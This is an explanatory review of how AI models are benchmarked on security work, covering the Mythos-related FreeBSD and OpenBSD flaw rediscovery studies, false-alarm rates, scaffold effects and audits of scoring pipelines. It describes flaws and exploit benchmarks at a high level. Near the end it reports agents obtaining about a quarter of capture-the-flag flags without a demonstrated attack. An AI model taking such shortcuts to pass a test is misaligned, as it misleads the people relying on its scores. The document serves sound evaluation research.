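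A benchmark can also have far fewer targets than tasks. SRE-Bench's 262 tasks come from 19 programs, and many of the tasks differ only in how the researchers compiled or protected the same program.

Erdem's 400 runs all used one server design. Password reuse was possible only because the file server held a readable password file. The first successful exploit came on average between the fourth and sixth turns, and a harder target would probably have delayed it. Erdem calls a study with several targets the most important follow-up. Repeated runs on a cyber range have the same limitation, because each range is a single network.

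## Experiments that change how much context the model is given

Testers may give a model a single function, a whole file or a whole repository, with or without a hint about what to look for. In April 2026 several security companies tested models on the same two flaws with different amounts of context and reached opposite conclusions about what the models could do.

### Two flaws from the Mythos announcement

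Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to a limited group of partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described flaws the model found in widely used software. FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, copied data from the network into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it fitted. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw in which a missing range check and an arithmetic overflow together let a list reach a state that should have been impossible, which crashed the machine.

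Anthropic's scaffold gave each copy of the model the source code, a running version of the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. It assigned each copy a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most promising, and a final copy checked the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and yielded several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Because the thousand runs covered many files, they don't give a success rate for the file that contained the flaw.

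The security company AISLE soon argued that much cheaper models could do the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, gave eight such models only the function that contained each flaw. Most of the models were free to download, and each answered in a single call without tools. Fort also included hints in the prompts. He explained that the FreeBSD function handles data from the network, and for OpenBSD he told the models to consider what happens when numbers wrap around.

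All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. On OpenBSD, GPT-OSS-120b earned an A+ for explaining the whole flaw and proposing a fix close to the real one. Kimi K2 earned an A− for explaining part of it. The other six received grades from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which received the F, described the code as robust.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but the sentence doesn't mention the isolated functions or the hints. Readers in a forum thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, objected that isolating the code might have removed most of the difficulty.

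### A whole file or the right function

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model ran eight times on each vulnerability with the whole file and eight times with only the relevant function. The prompt asked for the vulnerability but gave no hint about what it was.

When the models were given the whole file, no run produced a fully correct finding for either flaw, though some came close. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after proposing a different bug. GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding in two runs. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 missed the right function in every run, while Qwen mentioned it in all eight runs but made it the main finding only once.

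Isolating the function made a large difference. Semgrep divided the OpenBSD flaw into three components, and Opus 4.6 now identified at least two of them in all eight runs. But only 3 of the 40 runs across the five models explained all three and concluded that the code was vulnerable. Judging by Semgrep's labels, models most often missed the number wraparound (in 36 of 40 runs), which AISLE's prompt had specifically told models to consider.

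Semgrep also scored answers more strictly than AISLE. In the function-only test on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini named the right function in all 24 of their runs, but none earned the top score, which required stating the size of the overflow or the limit that determines it. AISLE counted a model as successful if it found the overflow. The claims that every model found the flaw and that none did therefore differ partly because similar answers were scored differently.

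Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* seems to contradict Semgrep directly. Its tests also started from a whole file, yet Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of their runs.

Vidoc's appendix explains most of the disagreement. The model planned how to divide the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. For FreeBSD, the plan had 42 chunks, and the agent that found the flaw was told to focus on 58 lines containing the vulnerable function. The models therefore started with a whole file but examined it in pieces about as small as Semgrep's isolated functions. Each agent could also open other files to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Each chunk could produce its own finding, whereas Semgrep gave full credit only when the flaw was a run's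 main finding.

The difference in Opus 4.6's results on OpenBSD is unlikely to be luck. It succeeded in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs and all three of Vidoc's. If the setups were equivalent, all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs only one time in 165. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Vidoc's test is less certain. Even if the models were equally good, three successes in six runs would all come from one model one time in ten.

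*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports a more controlled test of six flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Three models each had three runs per flaw. They were given the right file and tools for reading the source, but no hints, and could submit one finding per file. Only 6 of the 54 attempts identified the intended flaw. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw in all of AISLE's runs on the isolated function, but it missed the flaw in all three attempts here and repeatedly proposed other problems in the same file.

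All three models failed mainly by settling early on a plausible alternative. They submitted many candidate findings, 53 in total. David and Gervais call one of the models Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, so its single success may be weak evidence about newer Claude models.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
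| Fort | One function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | One function, no hints | Right function in all runs of three models, never in full | 3 of 40 runs in full |
| Semgrep | Whole file | 0 of 40 runs in full | 0 of 40 runs in full |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, examined in chunks | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | Whole file, one finding per file | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

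None of these tests included Mythos Preview, so they cannot show how it would have done under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to judge, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time.

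### What a scaffold can supply

Fort acknowledges that results on isolated functions are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he argues that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search before the model analyses the code, so a model in a working system would see a similarly small piece. He thinks the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model.

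Vidoc's experiment supports part of this reply, since Opus 4.6 divided the file by itself and then found the OpenBSD flaw. The hints are harder to defend. A scaffold can give the model every function in turn without identifying which one matters, but it has no way to select the function that needs a reminder about number wraparound. It would have to give many kinds of hints for many functions, which costs more and creates more chances for false alarms.

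The conclusions also fit what the companies sell. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* it later advertised that system as a match for Mythos. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and recommends using conventional analysis to choose the code that a model examines. Vidoc argues that access to a model matters less than the workflow around it, and ends its article by promoting its product. Anthropic sells the models. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all published enough about their methods to explain why their results differ.

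### A safe program that looks vulnerable

A model that reports a flaw in every function would pass any test that contains only vulnerable code. For this reason, Semgrep's *Mythos* argues that rediscovering known flaws means little without false positive rates. AISLE had included one test of safe code, a short Java program from a public benchmark by OWASP, a software security foundation.

The program looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that changes the meaning of a database query, but it isn't. It builds a list with three entries: the word "safe", the user's input and the word "moresafe". It then removes the first entry, which moves the other two up one place, and puts the entry at position 1 into a query. Java counts positions from 0, so that entry is the constant "moresafe", and the user's input never reaches the database. A reader who forgets that the entries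 have moved will think the query contains the user's input.

Fort tested more than 25 models on the program. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each read it correctly in all three runs, and DeepSeek R1 did so in all four. Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-20b and Claude Opus 4.6 also got it right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the list wrongly and reported that the user's input would be returned. GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised false alarms. Qwen3 32B was right in three of four runs and o4-mini in one of three.

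AISLE describes this as close to inverse scaling, where smaller models do better than larger ones, but its detailed results are more mixed. Small models such as Gemma 4 31B, Codestral and Claude 3 Haiku failed, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models when AISLE first ran the test in May 2025, passed every time. DeepSeek R1 is cheap but, at 671 billion parameters, not small. The article's main text counts every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as a failure, but its appendix marks Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 as partly or borderline correct. The program is public and probably in many models' training data, so a right answer may come partly from memory.

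### The same function before and after its repair

After AISLE published its results, a reader reported that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function when given the repaired version. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code and raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. Qwen3 32B raised one false alarm and Codestral raised two, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm in every run. Fort suggests that the prompt encouraged the models to look for problems, which would help explain both the perfect detection and the false alarms.

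In most false alarms, the model argued that a negative length could pass the new check. This is wrong because FreeBSD declares the length as a type that cannot be negative. The models could not see that declaration, which is in another file, so isolating the function made the task harder in this respect. But they could still have rejected the argument from the code they had, because C would convert a negative length to a very large positive number before the comparison, and the check would reject it.

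These rates would make a scan of ordinary code almost useless. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw, and a model has the average rates from AISLE's test:

real reports = 10 × 18/18 = 10

false reports = 990 × 12/18 = 660

precision = 10 / (10 + 660) = 1.5%

The model would report 670 of the 1,000 functions, and a reviewer would have to check about 67 reports for every real flaw. The perfect detection rate would save the reviewer little work, because they could find the same ten flaws by reading all 1,000 functions.

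This calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict the precision of a real scan. The false alarm rate comes from 18 runs on one function, and half of those runs came from three models that were wrong every time. The repaired function is also unusually easy to flag by mistake, because it differs from a dangerous one only by an added check. Models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions.

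If the model still found all ten flaws, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of its reports to be correct. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 71%. A tester would need nearly 370 safe functions with no false alarms to lower that upper limit to 1%.

### What AISLE means by "jagged"

AISLE calls AI models' security ability "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, generation or price, and that a model can do well on one task and badly on the next. The results of the six models that completed the repair test illustrate this.

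| Model | Safe OWASP program | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code | Grade on OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Wrong | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Right | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right in 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Right | 3 of 3 | C |
| Codestral | Wrong | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Right in 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | F |

GPT-OSS-120b did best on both operating-system flaws but misread the simple Java program. DeepSeek R1 read the Java program correctly every time but was wrong about the repaired FreeBSD code every time, so its results are unlikely to be luck.

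The evidence for jaggedness across kinds of security work is weaker. Each column of the table is based on one piece of code, so a model may have failed because of something particular to that code. The OpenBSD grades come from a single call per model. DeepSeek R1 dismissed the wraparound in that call despite the hint, but a version of the same model mentioned it in two of Semgrep's eight runs without a hint. Some of the changes in ranking may also come from how readily a model flags code as vulnerable. Qwen3 32B tended to call code safe, which helped it on the safe examples and hurt it on OpenBSD.

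### Whole files with a checking stage

AISLE later tested its claim that a scaffold could supply the context. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that processes each file in a project separately. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, including where outside input enters. A second call uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several rounds of review then try to reject weak findings. The prompts focus on memory errors in C and C++ but do not point to a particular function.

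Six models each scanned the whole FreeBSD file three times before the repair and three times after it. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable version and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the repaired one. AISLE tested three of these models, GPT-OSS-120b, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3 32B, in both of its experiments. Together, they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs on the isolated function and 6 of 9 with the scanner. Their false alarms on the repaired code fell from 4 of 9 runs on the isolated function to 1 of 9 with the scanner.

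The amount of code, the prompts and the review stage all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Fort also counted only false reports of this particular flaw, and the scanner may have falsely reported others. When AISLE ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings passed the review stage. The team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely, and some were real bugs.

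These results support AISLE's claim that cheap models can find the FreeBSD flaw without being shown the right function. The OpenBSD flaw would have been a harder test, because only one of the eight models had fully explained it even when given the isolated function and a hint. Fort also scanned the OpenBSD kernel but reports no result for that flaw.

### Adding context on purpose

The companies changed several things at once, but a few academic and industry studies varied the context more systematically. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* gave four models different prompts for the same application. One prompt only asked for vulnerabilities, while a more detailed one listed types of flaws and warned about common false alarms. Some runs added a call graph, a map of which functions call each other and how outside input can reach them. The table shows the average number of confirmed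 security flaws over two runs.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last columns, which differ in both prompt and context. The small Gemma model found almost twice as many flaws in the last column as in the first, and GPT-5.5 found the same number in both. This fits the idea that a strong model can work out for itself what a weak one needs to be told, but the middle column suggests that most of the difference came from the prompt. Adding the call graph to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma.

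The call graph may not have caused GLM-5.1's large drop either. The model's runs cost about $71 each with the detailed prompt alone and $24 with the call graph added, so it probably did much more work without the call graph. With only two runs per setup, differences of a few flaws could easily be noise.

Extra context matters most when the flaw depends on code elsewhere. For such flaws, *ChainVul* (2026) compared giving models the code that the fix changed with giving them the chain of code that leads to the root cause. The chain raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, by 7.5% to 13.0%. Flaws that a model could recognise from a single operation were still easier to detect.

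*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding related functions, and models often did best with the code alone. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, had little room to improve because it was already 98.5% accurate without the extra code. Given that accuracy, its F1 score of 99.3% is possible only if nearly every example was vulnerable, so the experiment cannot show whether context reduces false alarms on safe code.

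A lack of context accounts for only some false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) classified 5,896 false alarms from whole-project scans by older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Code cut off at a function's boundary caused 15% of them, while misjudging the role of a particular point in the program caused 63%.

### Searching a whole repository

An agent with access to a whole repository has all the context it could need, but it must choose what to read. *Antaeus* (2026) compared agents that explored repositories freely with systems that examined every function under consideration. The Antaeus system, which adds context from the repository to each function, found a given confirmed flaw again in more than 85% of repeated runs. A simpler function-by-function scan reached at most about 81%, and every agent stayed below 60%. Antaeus also raised more false alarms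 than the agents, which its developers attribute to its examining more code.

A model can also find the flaw without recognising its importance. In *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities*, a developer tested 15 models on a private repository of about 350,000 lines. The main flaw was that the web page exposed a secret key to every visitor, and the server treated anyone with that key as a trusted service. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this flaw in all three runs, but its report listed a less serious issue first each time. GPT-5.4 mini listed the exposed key first in all three.

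The prompt gave the models a substantial hint by telling them to concentrate on areas including key handling and secrets exposed to browsers. The study also tested the models on only one main security flaw, and most models ran once. Still, a benchmark that awards a point for mentioning the flaw would have scored Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini equally, even though a busy reader of Haiku's report might have fixed the wrong thing first.

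### Source code and live websites

Context can also come from running a program and seeing how it responds. XBOW, which sells automated attacks that expose weaknesses in customers' websites, received early access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) tested the model on open-source web applications with known flaws. To succeed, a model had to exploit the flaw within 80 actions, such as running a script. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code.

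XBOW then compared the effects of removing the live website and removing the source code. All the models did best when they had both. Removing the website reduced success more, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. Losing the website reduced Mythos Preview's success less than other models', which fits XBOW's view that reading code is the model's greatest strength.

The scoring rule may explain this result. A model without the website can still identify a flaw by reading the code, but it cannot try out an attack and correct its mistakes, and XBOW gave no credit for an accurate description. A test that rewarded accurate reports might show that the source code matters more. Ziegler notes that many real flaws come from configuration or from the way safe components fit together, and so don't appear in the source code, but the benchmark contained no such flaws, so they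 cannot explain the result. The result also suits XBOW's business, as Ziegler acknowledges by calling live access the company's "value proposition".

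## Comparisons of the same models across kinds of security work

A model that does well on one kind of security work may do poorly on another. Several studies have tested this by giving the same models exam questions, attack puzzles, contests and log investigations. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) covers the widest range. It reports that models answered at least 70% of questions correctly on most sets of knowledge questions, but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of attack-and-defence contests and 22% of challenges involving robots.

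### From exam questions to live contests

Three models that scored almost the same on a test of security knowledge differed greatly at solving practical challenges. On the CyberMetric questions, GPT-5 scored 87%, Qwen3-32B 88% and alias1, a model made by Alias Robotics, 89%. With one attempt at each Cybench challenge, GPT-5 solved 28% and alias1 31%, but Qwen3-32B solved only 10%.

The headline figures exaggerate the drop from knowledge to practice, because the 20% to 40% scores are shares of machines won against another model. In each contest, two teams of AI agents had 20 minutes to attack each other's copy of a machine and protect their own. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two of ten machines, tied on four and lost on four. Two equally good models that tie 40% of the time will each win about 30% of the time, however skilled they are.

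The robot result comes from alias1 alone, which solved 6 of 27 challenges. The 95% confidence interval, about 9% to 42%, includes the model's 31% on Cybench. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that training data contains too little about robots, but the sample is too small to establish that robots are harder for alias1 than ordinary computers.

All these scores are now out of date. The best Cybench result in CAIBench was 46%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* reported 94% for GPT-5.5, although its setup was more lenient and allowed three submissions per challenge. At least on these puzzles, models now score as high as earlier models did on exam questions.

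### Attack puzzles and log investigations

*Beyond Success Rate* also offers a cleaner comparison, because it used the same basic scaffold for an offensive and a defensive test and changed only the tools. The offensive test was Cybench, and the defensive test was the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public competition from the log-search company Splunk. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks.

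BOTS has 31 scored questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The models searched the logs for answers and earned points for each correct one, minus a penalty for any hints received after wrong answers. For 23 of the questions, the testers also supplied the answers to earlier questions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Cybench | BOTS points |
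|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 94% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 26% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first test | 9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later test | 87% | 79% |

The weakest models did poorly on both Cybench and BOTS, but the order of the stronger models differed between the two. For the thirteen models that had the same spending limit on Cybench and did not refuse the whole test, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.75, using the later GPT-5.6 results. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without the three weakest models, it falls to 0.45. Opus 4.8 changed rank the most, from seventh on Cybench to first on BOTS.

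Fable 5's score of zero on Cybench doesn't measure its skill, because its safeguards blocked all 117 attempts before the model used any tool. On BOTS, they affected only 5 of 93 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 Cybench attempts in its first test. Its score rose to 87% in a later test, after the testers' account had passed an OpenAI identity check.

Sol's BOTS score fell by almost 13 points over the same period, and two smaller GPT-5.6 models lost 12 and 14. The cause is unclear, because the identity check, the date and OpenAI's servers may all have contributed. These drops are larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

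Models may have earned some of their BOTS points from memory, because Splunk published the competition in 2017 and answers are online. When the testers gave models only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 50%, and Fable 5 earned 15%. When the testers added the earlier answers, Opus reached 75% and Fable 20%. Fable's 88% is therefore better evidence of skill at investigation than Opus's 94%, although Opus may also have been able to find the answers it already knew by searching the logs.

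The paper concludes that extra spending helps with attack puzzles (Cybench) but does little for investigations (BOTS). DeepSeek v4 Flash fits this pattern. Raising its limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt added 10 points on Cybench and none on BOTS. It made 4,450 tool calls on BOTS, compared with 603 for Opus. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because the higher limit added 7 points on BOTS and 3 on Cybench.

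### Matching the scaffold to the model

CAIBench also reports that a good match between model and scaffold improves results by a factor of up to 2.6. The figure comes from contests between alias1, running in Alias Robotics' own scaffold, and four rival agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, on two of the easiest machines. Both the model and the scaffold differed in every contest, so the results can't show how much the match between them contributed.

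The calculation also favours alias1, because it compares that model's best scores from four contests with each rival's score in its only contest. Averages from the same contests give a much smaller lead. In its match against Claude Code, alias1 took about 57% of the points to Claude Code's 43%, or 1.35 times as many.

*Cyber Model Arena*, a set of tests from the cloud security company Wiz, gives better evidence because it runs the same model in several scaffolds. The table shows results for two of the models, and each percentage uses the best of three runs on each task.

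| Model and scaffold | Flaws in code (176 tasks) | API flaws (19) | Web puzzles (31) | Cloud attacks (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 49% | 84% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode | 15% | 79% | 42% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Gemini CLI | 12% | 37% | 39% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 37% | 55% | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 in OpenCode | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 in Claude Code | 9% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
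| GPT-5.2 in Gemini CLI | 1% | 32% | 3% | 0% |

Changing the scaffold cut Opus 4.6's score for finding flaws in code to a quarter of what it was, but hardly affected its score on web puzzles. GPT-5.2 found the most code flaws when run in OpenAI's Codex, but the most API flaws (weaknesses in the interfaces that programs use to communicate) when run in Claude Code. The API result could be luck, since there were only 19 API tasks.

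Models sometimes do better in another company's scaffold than in their own developer's. Three of the four Gemini models that Wiz tested found more code flaws when run in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Google's Gemini CLI. Opus 4.6 spent an average of 8.2 minutes per task in Claude Code and 3.7 in Gemini CLI, so models may do worse in some scaffolds because they stop sooner.

Scaffolds affect performance in defensive work too. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) reports that models did better when they followed a fixed sequence of analysis steps than when they reasoned freely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), asking questions about an incident one at a time instead of all at once raised GPT-4o's score on recordings of network traffic from 30% to 51% and GPT-5's from 75% to 88%. Adding a step that summarised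 the output of forensic tools helped GPT-4o in every category but slightly lowered GPT-5's score on malware, where the files were small enough for the model to read whole.

### Defensive tests with different amounts of guidance

Defensive benchmarks differ greatly in how much of the investigation the testers do in advance. The testers did most of it for *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. They gave models either a report of what a malicious program did in a sealed test machine or a written report on an attacker's methods, and asked multiple-choice questions about it. Models answered 15% to 28% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of those on threat reports.

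These scores look low because a question can have several right options, and a model must choose all of them and no wrong ones. The malware test has up to ten options per question, and a model that judges each option correctly 88% of the time would get only 28% of the ten-option questions fully right. The threat report questions have up to six options, and a model with 90% accuracy per option would get 53% of the six-option questions fully right. Random guessing would score about 0.6% on the malware test and 1.7% on the threat reports.

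Deason and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained much less here than in mathematics and coding. They suggest that these models had too little training in security analysis. They tested models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, but a more recent result is similar. In *Beyond Success Rate*, setting GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort raised its BOTS score only from 81.0% to 81.4%.

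Other tests give the models questions but require them to search for the evidence themselves. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), from Microsoft, gives them 57 tables of logs and awards partial credit for intermediate steps. Its best score is 0.606 out of 1. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* quotes an earlier version, in which the best score was 0.368.

Jajodia and colleagues, from Concordia University and a Canadian defence research agency, built a similar test with 229 questions about 25 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident correctly, but got every answer right in only 8 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every answer right in 5. The questions build on each other, so an early mistake often spoiled later answers. Because all the incidents came from public training sites, the researchers also tried models on newer exercises. GPT-5 answered 17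 of 20 questions correctly on exercises published after its training data ended, so memory alone doesn't explain its results.

AuditBench gives models little guidance. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs from 51 scenarios, some with an attack and some with only ordinary activity. The models had to judge whether an alert was real or look for one type of malicious activity. Several detected data theft well, with few false alarms. On the other tasks, they often reported harmless activity as an attack, especially when it involved unusual file names or many events. Larger models did not always outperform smaller ones.

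Models get the least help of all in Simbian's *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), and they score by far the worst on it. They are given a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and must give the exact time of every malicious event. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average.

Simbian later tested 11 models and announced the much better-sounding result that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence for each tactic. Tactics are the attackers' aims listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Security Today (2026) gives a range from 63% for Resource Development, in which attackers prepare their tools and infrastructure, to 25% for Collection, in which they gather data to steal. A model needed 50% on every tactic to pass, and none did.

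In the same tests, Opus 4.6 had a coverage score of 0.46 but found only 4.49% of the malicious events, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. If its lowest result for any tactic was 25%, the per-tactic score must count something other than events, because a model that found at least a quarter of the events for every tactic would have found at least a quarter overall. The coverage score of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean that the model found nearly half of the malicious events.

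Counting events may also make the models look worse than they were. One malicious program can leave hundreds of log records, and an analyst may need to find only a few of them to know what to do. Chona and colleagues derived their list of malicious events from Sigma rules, which are public patterns for recognising attacks in logs. A conventional scanner using those rules should find nearly all the events, so a model with ordinary security software might do far better than one limited to 50 database queries.

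That limitation is convenient for Simbian, which sells a defensive system built around AI models and argues that models need such a system. The company says in SecurityBrief that it reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites. That figure can't be compared with the share of events found, because if 95% of alerts are harmless, a system that dismisses every alert is 95% accurate but finds no attacks.

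The academic and Microsoft benchmarks also show that models do not yet investigate reliably, but they don't support Simbian's description of the results as a dramatic failure. Of the 11 models that Jajodia and colleagues tested, the two strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, answered about four-fifths of the questions, while the others answered between 7% and 71%. Guidance in the questions probably explains much of the gap between the strongest models' scores and Simbian's results. For example, asking whether the logs show port scanning, and from which address, specifies what to look for and how many answers to give.

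### Why investigations are hard to score

Investigations are harder to score than capture-the-flag challenges, because nobody knows in advance how many malicious events the logs contain or whether any are missing. Testers who stage the attack themselves, as Anand and colleagues did for about half of their scenarios, know the right answers, but a staged incident is simpler than a real one, which happens while staff are working and other software is running.

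An investigator also has to judge when to stop, because stopping too early may leave the intruder inside and never stopping means neglecting other alerts. Black Hat MEA reports that in Simbian's tests, some models ended the search with queries left because they believed they had finished. Newer models seem more persistent. In the test by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and GPT-5 on 0.4%.

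Most scoring rules treat giving up and answering wrongly as the same failure. In that test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini had similar failure rates, at 62% and 59% of the questions. But Gemini gave up on 26% and answered 36% wrongly, while o3-mini gave up on only 1% and answered 58% wrongly. An analyst would probably prefer Gemini's failures, because people still know to look into an unanswered question, whereas a wrong answer can misdirect the investigation.

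SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, argues that multiple-choice tests leave out the hardest part of security work. The test supplies the question and the evidence, so the model doesn't have to decide what to look at, when to ask for more data or when to pass the case to a colleague. SentinelLABS reviewed four benchmarks and found none that measured results such as the time taken to detect or contain an attack. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues similarly, and recommends tests built on the kind of customer data that CrowdStrike holds.

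Deason and colleagues accept that multiple choice is less realistic, but chose it because the results are repeatable and easy to interpret. Free-form reports usually need a human expert or another AI model to grade them, and SentinelLABS itself warns that AI graders can be biased and easy to game. Asking hundreds of narrow questions also helps testers detect moderate differences between models.

Some defensive tasks can be both realistic and automatically scored. In *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues), models read a threat report, explore the available logs and write a rule to detect the attack. Testers can run the rule on recordings of staged attacks and check what it catches. This covers only one part of a security team's work, but a model has to make several decisions of its own before it can write a good rule.

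### Comparing scores and comparing rankings

Simbian mainly claims that defence is harder than offence for AI models. *Beyond Success Rate* seems to show the opposite for 8 of 15 models, which scored higher on BOTS than on Cybench. This count leaves out Fable 5 and uses the later GPT-5.6 results. Neither set of results can settle the question, because testers could reverse the apparent order of offence and defence by choosing easier or harder examples of either. BOTS might look easy because of its hints and public answers, and the Cyber Defense Benchmark might look hard because it counts every event.

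The same problem is worse in CAIBench, where the type of task, difficulty, scaffold and scoring rule all change between the exam questions and the contests. A drop from 89% to 25% could come from any of these changes.

Rankings are a little safer to compare than scores, since a harder test or a stricter rule usually lowers every model's result. Opus 4.8's rise from seventh place to first is therefore more informative than the 18 points between its two scores. But rankings can still mislead, because refusals, memorised answers and unsuitable scaffolds affect some models far more than others. Anand and colleagues found that the same change to a prompt could help one model and harm another on identical logs. They advise against using AuditBench to rank models unless testers also try different prompts and ways of presenting the data.

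## Audits of benchmark scores and of how flags were obtained

The prompt is only one of many testing choices that can affect a model's score. *MEQA* (2025), an early review, gave most security question-and-answer benchmarks low ratings for prompt robustness and reliability. Two larger audits followed in 2026. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight such benchmarks and found that changing a single setting could shift a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined capture-the-flag challenges and found that agents obtained about a quarter of the flags without a demonstrated attack.

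### Five stages between a question and a score

An evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a model's output into a score. Berriche and colleagues, who work at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, divide it into five stages:

1. Dataset: the questions and their official answers.
2. Prompt: the instructions, examples and formatting around each question.
3. Inference: the settings for generating a response, such as its maximum length.
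4. Extraction and scoring: the rules for finding the answer in the response and marking it.
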